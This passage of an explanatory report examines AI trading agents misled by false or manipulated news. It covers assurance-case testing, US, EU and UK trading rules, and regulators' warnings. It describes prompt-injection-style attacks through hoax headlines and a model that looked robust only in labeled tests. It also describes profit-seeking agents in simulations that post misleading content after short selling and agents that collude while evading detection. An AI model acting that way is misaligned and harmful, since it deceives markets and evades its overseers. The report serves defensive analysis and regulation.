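A reviewer can also rerun the decision many times with and without the suspect headline. Repeated runs are needed because leading models made the same decision on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time in a study that Ren and colleagues cite. If the agent bought in 18 of 20 runs with the headline and 2 of 20 without it, the headline was probably the cause. This test works only while the firm can still use the same model, and vendors sometimes update models without notice. The agent must also be unable to edit the records, or they would be no more reliable than its own explanation of what it did.

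### Building the assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It starts with a claim specific enough to be proven false. For example, a fund with $1 million might claim that buying shares on one false story can't cost it more than 5% of its capital. The fund doesn't borrow, and its code limits all purchases based on unconfirmed news to $50,000.

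If the code works, this claim follows from arithmetic, because a share can't lose more than its whole price. A claim of 1% would be much weaker, because it holds only if the price never falls by more than 20% before the fund can sell. Emulex fell 59% in 16 minutes, which would have cost the fund $29,500, or about 3% of its capital.

The fund's argument also needs a threat model. An attacker who can only post text can't change the fund's code, but might make a false story appear in several places so that the code treats it as confirmed. The fund would then need a separate cap on its total holding in any company. An insider could directly mark a false item as confirmed or alter the record of what the fund owns. Past incidents show that hoaxes and hijacked accounts are realistic threats, but the fund has to judge which other attackers to include.

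Tests should place false items in the feed as ordinary news, without a warning label, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked immune only in the labeled test. An agent that passes all 300 of 300 independent tests could still fail about 1% of the time on that kind of attack, and the tests don't cover attacks that nobody has thought of.

The fund should also test each control, because one that has never blocked anything may not work. In Zhang's system, four strategies stayed in draft mode for days, so their stop-losses were never active, but every screen showed the strategies as normal. A practice run with a false report that should trigger the cap would reveal such a fault.

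Loss is harder to measure than changed trades. The fund should run the complete system, including its limits and broker connection, over many past periods, and compare the results under false news with those under harmless changes to the feed. It should report the worst losses as well as the average, because misled agents in earlier backtests sometimes made money by luck. These tests can show how the system would have behaved at past prices but not how other traders would react, so the fund's estimate of losses in a real panic depends partly on judgment.

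Records can provide firmer evidence. An independent reviewer could pick past trades at random and try to reconstruct each one without asking the agent. The share of trades reconstructed would directly measure how good the records are, though the fund would still have to decide what share is acceptable.

Finally, the fund should repeat the tests whenever the model, its instructions or its news sources change. There is good evidence that models respond differently to the same false report, so old results may not apply to a new version. To catch changes that a vendor doesn't announce, the fund could run a fixed set of true and false items through the model every day and look for unusual differences. The fund would also have to judge how large a difference should stop trading. The cap doesn't depend on which model proposes the trade, so that part of the argument still holds after a model change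 as long as the code and its connections stay the same.

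## What do the rules require, and what worries regulators?

Anyone who knowingly posts a false story to move a share price breaks the law in the United States and the European Union. A firm whose software trades on that story may not have broken any rule, as long as it had reasonable controls on its orders. Those controls cover the size, price and number of orders, but not whether the text behind them is true. None of the main US and EU trading rules expressly requires a firm to test its system against false text.

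An invented case shows how the rules apply. A trader sells short 10,000 shares at $50, then posts from an anonymous account that police have arrested the company's chief executive. A firm's text-driven trading system reads the post and sells 40,000 shares at an average of $48. The trader buys back the borrowed shares at the low of $46 and makes $40,000. The company denies the story, the price returns to $50, and the firm is $80,000 worse off than if it had kept its shares.

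### The trader who posted the story

In the US, the trader has broken Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule. It prohibits schemes to defraud and false statements of important facts in connection with buying or selling securities. The SEC must prove that the trader meant to deceive people or, in most courts, was reckless about the truth. It doesn't have to prove that anyone believed the post or lost money. Section 9(a)(4) of the Securities Exchange Act also applies, because it covers people who trade a share and make false statements to get others to trade it.

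The SEC has used these powers against false posts. In 2015 it charged James Craig, a Scottish trader, over tweets from accounts that imitated well-known research firms. One company's shares fell 28% before Nasdaq halted trading, though Craig made little profit.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation is stricter in one respect. It covers anyone who spreads information likely to give a false signal about a share, if they knew or ought to have known that the information was false. Another user who believes the arrest story and reposts it would not commit fraud in the US unless they were reckless, but could be liable in the EU if a careful person would have noticed that the story was false. Journalists get more protection, because regulators must take press freedom and professional codes into account unless the journalist profited or meant to mislead.

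The word "likely" also means that an EU regulator does not have to show that the price moved. The investor in Sichuan who argued that the false articles had no real effect on the market would probably have lost that argument in Europe too.

Changes that readers can't see are harder to fit into these rules. If someone swaps a Latin letter for a Cyrillic one in a true headline, nobody has made a false statement. Rule 10b-5 also bans deceptive schemes, and the EU regulation bans deceptive devices, so both could still apply. But the EU ban covers only behavior that affects a price or is likely to. An attack that lowers one small fund's return by a few percentage points might not move a price, and prosecutors would then have to rely on laws against hacking or ordinary fraud.

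A company that words an accurate filing so that software scores bad news as good is in an even stronger legal position. US courts judge whether a statement is misleading by its effect on a reasonable investor, and it is unclear whether software could count as one.

The firm could sue the trader for its $80,000 under Rule 10b-5, but it would have to show that it relied on the false statement and that this caused its loss. Records linking the order to the post would help. The firm's case might be weaker if it let its system trade on any anonymous post, because a court could ask whether relying on such a source was reasonable.

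### The firm whose system sold

The main US rule for the firm is the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which applies to brokers that send orders to an exchange for themselves or for customers. A broker must have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they repeat earlier ones. The broker must control these checks itself and review them every year.

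The rule doesn't apply directly to a hedge fund that is not a broker, but the fund's orders pass through a broker's checks. The fund's manager also owes its clients a duty of care, which could matter if the system kept losing money on obvious hoaxes.

In the EU, the equivalent rules come from MiFID II, the main law on investment services, and RTS 6, a detailed standard under it. They apply to investment firms that use algorithmic trading, in which a computer decides details such as whether, when and at what price to place an order, with little or no human involvement. The rules might therefore not cover an agent that needs a person's approval for every trade.

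The table shows how the required controls would affect the sale in the example.

| Control | Required by | Would it stop the sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on order size | Both | Only if the cap is below about $2 million |
| Limits on order price | Both | No, if the order is close to the market price |
| Block on repeated orders | Both | No, if the system sends one order |
| Kill function that cancels all open orders | RTS 6 | Only if someone uses it before the order executes |
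| Surveillance of the firm's own trading for manipulation | RTS 6 | No, because the firm is not manipulating the price |

If the firm has these controls and they work, it has probably complied with both sets of rules, even though it sold because of a lie. But if the system keeps selling until it exceeds its capital limit, the firm would be at fault for weak controls, and regulators would not need to show that anyone meant to do harm.

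Regulators have enforced these duties, including in two cases that did not involve false text. In 2013 the SEC fined Knight Capital $12 million over the software failure described earlier, its first case under the market access rule. In 2024 UK regulators fined Citigroup's London business almost £62 million after a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked part of the order, but the firm still sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest.

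In a 2015 notice, FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, recommended practices for trading software in areas such as risk assessment, code development, testing and compliance. People who design trading algorithms for a broker must register with FINRA and pass an exam. In 2024 FINRA reminded brokers that its rules apply to language models as they do to any other technology.

Wang and Saxena note that market rules require controls that none of the 15 academic trading agents they rated has. This isn't itself a violation, because the rules apply to firms, not published code. A broker using one of these designs would have to add the controls, but a private individual would not.

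### Does any rule require a test against false text?

RTS 6 comes closest to addressing false or manipulated text. Before a firm uses a new algorithm, it must test that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways, doesn't contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets. A supervisor could reasonably argue that selling everything after a false report of an arrest is unintended behavior. But the firm could reply that the system sold on bad news, as its designers intended.

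The more specific tests in RTS 6 address dangers other than false posts. Every year a firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. It must also simulate cyberattacks on its systems. A false post adds only one message to the load and doesn't require a break-in, so a system could pass both tests and still treat the post as true.

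Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to protect them, where appropriate, against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. But the Act's list of high-risk uses in finance covers credit scoring of individuals and the pricing of life and health insurance, not trading. A bank may therefore have to protect its credit-scoring model against manipulated text, but not the model it uses to trade its own money.

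The Act also requires companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the most powerful general-purpose models, to carry out adversarial testing. This testing concerns large-scale risks from the model itself. It wouldn't measure how often a trading firm's own agent acts on false news about a company.

### The broker that lets in a customer's agent

Now suppose the seller is a Robinhood customer instead of a firm, and the customer's AI agent reads the post and sells $1,400 of shares. The market access rule still applies to the broker, but an order this small would pass every check, as would the same order from thousands of other customers. The rule also requires limits on a broker's combined orders, but these are meant to protect the broker's finances, and customers selling shares they already own pose little risk to them.

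Another US rule, Regulation Best Interest, requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend a trade. It is unclear what this means for an agent the customer brought from elsewhere. In June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats sent the SEC 13 questions about agent trading. They point out that brokers' disclosures deny any role in supervising, recommending or auditing these agents. They ask whether connecting such an agent changes the broker's duties, and whether the agent or its developer should have to register as a broker or adviser.

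It is not obvious whether US law would treat a language model that gives financial advice as an investment adviser. The law defines an adviser broadly, as someone paid to advise others about securities, but in 1985 the Supreme Court excluded publishers of newsletters that give every reader the same advice. A general-purpose chatbot resembles such a publisher in some ways, since its developer sells the same product to everyone. An agent that chooses trades for one customer's account looks much more like an adviser.

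The SEC chairman's general position is that firms remain responsible for the results of the tools they deploy (Atkins, 2026, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*). *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) makes the good objection that it isn't clear who deployed the tool when a broker provides the account, another company provides the model and the customer connects the two. The principle is easier to apply to the agents that Robinhood began offering inside its own app in September, after both the speech and the letter.

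The EU imposes strict duties on firms that give clients direct electronic access, which lets clients send orders to an exchange under the firm's trading code. The firm must check that these clients are suitable, set limits for them and monitor their trading. But a customer who trades through an ordinary brokerage app usually doesn't have this access. RTS 6 doesn't apply to a private customer's agent either, because the customer isn't an investment firm.

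British regulators see similar gaps. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, found that it remains unsettled who is accountable and who pays compensation when an AI agent's transaction goes wrong, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Firms will also need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what it was allowed to do. Some financial institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts.

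### When nobody told the model to manipulate

Intent is hard to establish when a trading system misleads others without being told to, as profit-seeking programs have learned to do in simulations. Suppose the firm in the example gives its system a social media account and tells it only to maximize profit. The system learns that gloomy posts lower prices and starts posting them after selling short, without anyone at the firm knowing.

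Under Rule 10b-5, the SEC would have to find a person who intended the deception or was reckless about it. That would be difficult if the behavior was new and hard to foresee, but easier if an employee had seen that the posts regularly came just after short sales and had left the system running. The SEC can bring some fraud cases for carelessness under Section 17(a) of the Securities Act, but that section protects buyers, so it fits a system that praises a share before selling it better than one that criticizes a share before buying it back.

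Some offenses depend even more directly on intent. US law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it executes. A program that learned to place and cancel orders because this was profitable would do the same damage as a deliberate spoofer, but a prosecutor would still need to prove that a person intended the orders to be canceled.

The gap is narrower in the EU. The Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation through trades mainly by its effect, such as giving a false signal about supply or demand, and does not require proof of intent. Liability for false posts would depend on whether the firm ought to have known they were false. A firm that never checked what its system was posting would find it hard to argue that it couldn't have known. Criminal penalties, though, generally still depend on intent.

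Regulators can also avoid having to prove intent by punishing failures to supervise. RTS 6 requires a firm to monitor its own trading for signs of manipulation, and a firm can break that rule without intending to manipulate the market. In Britain, named senior managers are accountable for their part of a firm. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, warned in 2024 that heads of trading would be held responsible if their AI systems caused harm.

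Tacit coordination is the hardest case. US and EU competition law both prohibit agreements between rivals, and EU law also covers looser forms of cooperation, but neither normally prohibits a firm from simply watching its rivals and adapting to them. If trading programs coordinated as they did in the simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, an investigator might find neither an agreement nor a false signal.

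### What have regulators warned about?

Official warnings about AI in trading rarely mention false text. The clearest exception is the letter from House Democrats, in which Foster and Sherman ask whether the SEC has assessed the risk that agents could act on manipulated information, prompt injection or social media rumors. The letter shows that some members of Congress are concerned about this risk, but it is not evidence of how large the risk is.

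Other warnings touch on it indirectly. Investment Week's *FCA chief* (2026) reports that in October Nikhil Rathi, the head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), said AI had magnified the risks of volatility, concentration and market abuse. Market abuse includes spreading false stories, but also insider trading and much else. In a 2025 report on capital markets, IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, listed malicious uses of AI among the main risks, alongside flawed models and data, dependence on outside suppliers, and the way people interact with AI. In a 2024 statement about error more than deception, ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, told investment firms that unreliable AI output could harm retail clients and that management remained responsible for decisions made with AI.

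FINRA's 2026 oversight report is also mostly about error. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) describes FINRA's concerns about poor data, biased models and AI-written messages to clients. FINRA's report also covers agents that act without human approval or exceed their authority. However, an agent could have approval, stay within its authority and still lose its owner's money by trading on a false story.

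Regulators pay far more attention to herding, in which AI agents respond alike to the same triggers. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in the speech *Agents of change* that this could amplify volatility in a crisis. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to study which features of an agent's design cause herding. Their Project Logos simulates markets with AI agents as portfolio managers.

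Breeden also suggested that researchers explore controls that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, but did not present these controls as a policy. Wang and Saxena write that the Bank warned in mid-2026 that agents could trigger a meltdown. Breeden's speech was more tentative than that.

Research on herding is relevant even when it doesn't mention false text, because a false headline can lead many agents to trade the same way. But a simulation in which every agent receives true news can show only how far agents push a price after a shock, not how easily an attacker could cause one.

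Hall has warned about collusion as well as herding. In the 2024 speech, he said trading agents might collude in ways that evade detection, Global Trading reports. In October 2025, he told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026, he again warned that agents could collude, and said they could also amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). His warnings are about what agents could do, so they are consistent with his 2025 assessment of the risk at the time.

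Regulators also worry that firms rely on too few suppliers. If many firms use the same cloud company, one failure there can stop them all, even if their models classify the news differently. A joint report by Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, and its financial consumer agency uses the worldwide computer outage of July 2024 as an example. Randall puts the cost of that outage at about $5.4 billion. The report dates from 2024, so it has little information about today's trading agents.

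The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, is most worried about hacking. In an August 2026 letter, its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and cost of cyberattacks enough to undermine confidence across the financial system. He also warned about borrowing by investors and about AI companies and their suppliers investing in one another. Hackers can also spread false text, as the hijacking of the Associated Press account showed. Better security at publishers would therefore protect trading systems too, but it would not stop false posts from ordinary accounts.

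### What the figures measure

The best official figures come from a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026. Business Quarter reports these results for firms that answered the full survey:

| How firms use AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---:|
| To support decisions that people control | 80% |
| To take actions within set restrictions | 46% |
| With conditional autonomy | 22% |
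| With broad autonomy | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can use several kinds of agent. They also cover financial services in general, so the 46% could include agents that sort customer complaints or process payments. Breeden said evidence from market practitioners suggested that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. That fits the Financial Policy Committee's view in November that agents still play a limited part in the most important financial functions.

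A research agent can still pass on a false report. If a trader buys because of an agent's news summary, the agent would count in the survey as supporting a human decision. The 2% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many firms a false report could mislead.

The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC's April Warning* says the top three cloud providers account for 73% of AI infrastructure across financial firms, but the number appears to come from the Bank and FCA's 2024 survey, which counted how often firms named each provider, not how much computing they bought. In the same survey, the top three model providers accounted for 44% of the times firms named a model provider. This figure matters more for herding, because two firms can rent computers from the same company and run completely different models on them.

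Only about a third of firms in the 2024 survey said they completely understood their own AI, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. This is some evidence that many firms would struggle to explain a bad trade, although the question was not about trading.

Neither survey measured how often false text changes a trade or how much money firms lose as a result. Regulators base their warnings about herding and collusion largely on simulations, theory and past crashes. Taking precautions on that basis is reasonable, because waiting for data from another crash would be expensive. But regulators can't tell from this evidence whether false text needs its own rule.

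### Are new rules needed?

The case against new rules starts with the fact that a broker must already control its orders, whether a person, a simple program or a language model produced them. Atkins argues that it is a mistake to treat AI as a break with the past that needs a whole new set of rules. He also argues that the SEC should not tell firms which models to use, because such rules would soon be out of date. He concedes that errors could spread at alarming speed if many firms use the same tools.

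Atkins points to the electronic trading systems of the 1990s. The SEC first handled them case by case and with targeted guidance, then wrote a dedicated rule only once it understood the market. The comparison is partly useful, but those systems matched orders and did not decide what to buy. They also spread over several years, whereas agent trading at Robinhood grew rapidly within months.

A badly designed rule could also do harm. If regulators required automated traders to confirm every news item before trading, prices would take longer to reflect true news, and people trading on the same news without software would gain an unjustified advantage.

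Breeden argues that regulators must keep asking whether technology-neutral rules are still enough, because they were not written with autonomous agents in mind. She also thinks it is unrealistic for a person to check everything an agent does. Her emphasis has changed since 2024. According to Slaughter and May, she said then that the Bank did not yet need to change its approach, though she already noted that existing rules were not built for such systems.

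The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee has accused the authorities of waiting too long. Breeden's April reply, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), rejects the description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see". The Financial Policy Committee has since asked the Bank and the FCA for more work on agents in payments and financial markets. Rathi, the FCA's chief, takes a position somewhere in between. He said in June that traditional rule-making would not work in all areas because AI was changing faster than the law, according to MLex's *AI’s rapid evolution forces regulatory rethink, FCA chief Rathi says* (2026).

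International bodies have so far preferred guidance to binding rules. Business Quarter reports that the FSB has drawn up 12 practices for responsible use of AI, covering areas such as management oversight, testing and incident handling. The FSB can't impose them, so their effect depends on national regulators.

In 2023 the US SEC proposed a rule that would have made brokers and advisers remove conflicts of interest from the technology they use with investors, or neutralize the effects. It would have covered, for example, an app that encourages customers to trade more because the broker earns money from each trade. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Foster and Sherman want the agency to return to the issues the proposal raised, but the rule would have done little about false text, because an agent with no conflict of interest can still trade on a hoax.

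The lawmakers asked for answers by July 31. elmerdata.ai found no public reply by August 13, and noted that the rulemaking plans the SEC announced in July included nothing on agent trading. The lack of a public reply proves little, because the letter was a request from members of the minority party, and agencies often answer such letters late, privately or not at all.

A new law may not be necessary for trading firms. European supervisors could state that testing under RTS 6 should include false news, and FINRA could add the same point to its guidance on software testing. A firm would then have to show how its system responds to an invented report and what limits the loss, but could choose its own model and controls. This would cost far less than confirming every news item, and the test results would give regulators some of the data they lack.

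Such guidance would not settle who is responsible for a customer's own agent. The broker can see the orders but not the news the agent read, the developer knows the model but not the customer's finances, and the customer may understand neither. The SEC could at least say which safeguards in the lawmakers' letter, such as position limits, approval procedures and transaction logs, it expects from brokers. Brokers could apply all three without knowing which model a customer uses.
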